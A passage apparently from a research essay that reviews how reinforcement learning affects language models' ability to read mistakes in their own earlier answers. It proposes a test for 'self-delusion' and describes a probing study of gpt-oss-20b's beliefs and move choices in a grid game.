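Whether the training history includes the model's earlier answers is a further factor, not among the four, that three of the studies isolate. Kumar and colleagues, Chung and colleagues, and *Pigeonholing* each compared one form of reinforcement learning with another, and the form that included earlier answers was better at handling them. A model can therefore go through a great deal of reinforcement learning with almost no practice at reading mistakes in its own finished answers. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend hours looking for the TEA even after reinforcement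 learning.

None of these experiments measures how reinforcement learning changes a model's beliefs about a hidden fact. Researchers could test this by having a model state a guess it can't check, both before and after training, and comparing how much stating the guess raises the probability the model gives to that answer. If that increase shrank towards zero after training, that would show the training had reduced self-delusion. Better scores on maths or household tasks wouldn't show this, since they can come from making fewer mistakes or copying less.

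In a related measurement, Okcu and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b before and after it reasoned about each move in their grid game. They used probes to decode the model's beliefs about the state of the game, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. From those estimates, they calculated how much value each move lost relative to the best move. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, which means the model's moves became more consistent with its decoded beliefs. This happened even though those beliefs became less precise, with the probes identifying the agent's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. The whole grid was visible throughout, so the result concerns how a model uses information it already has.
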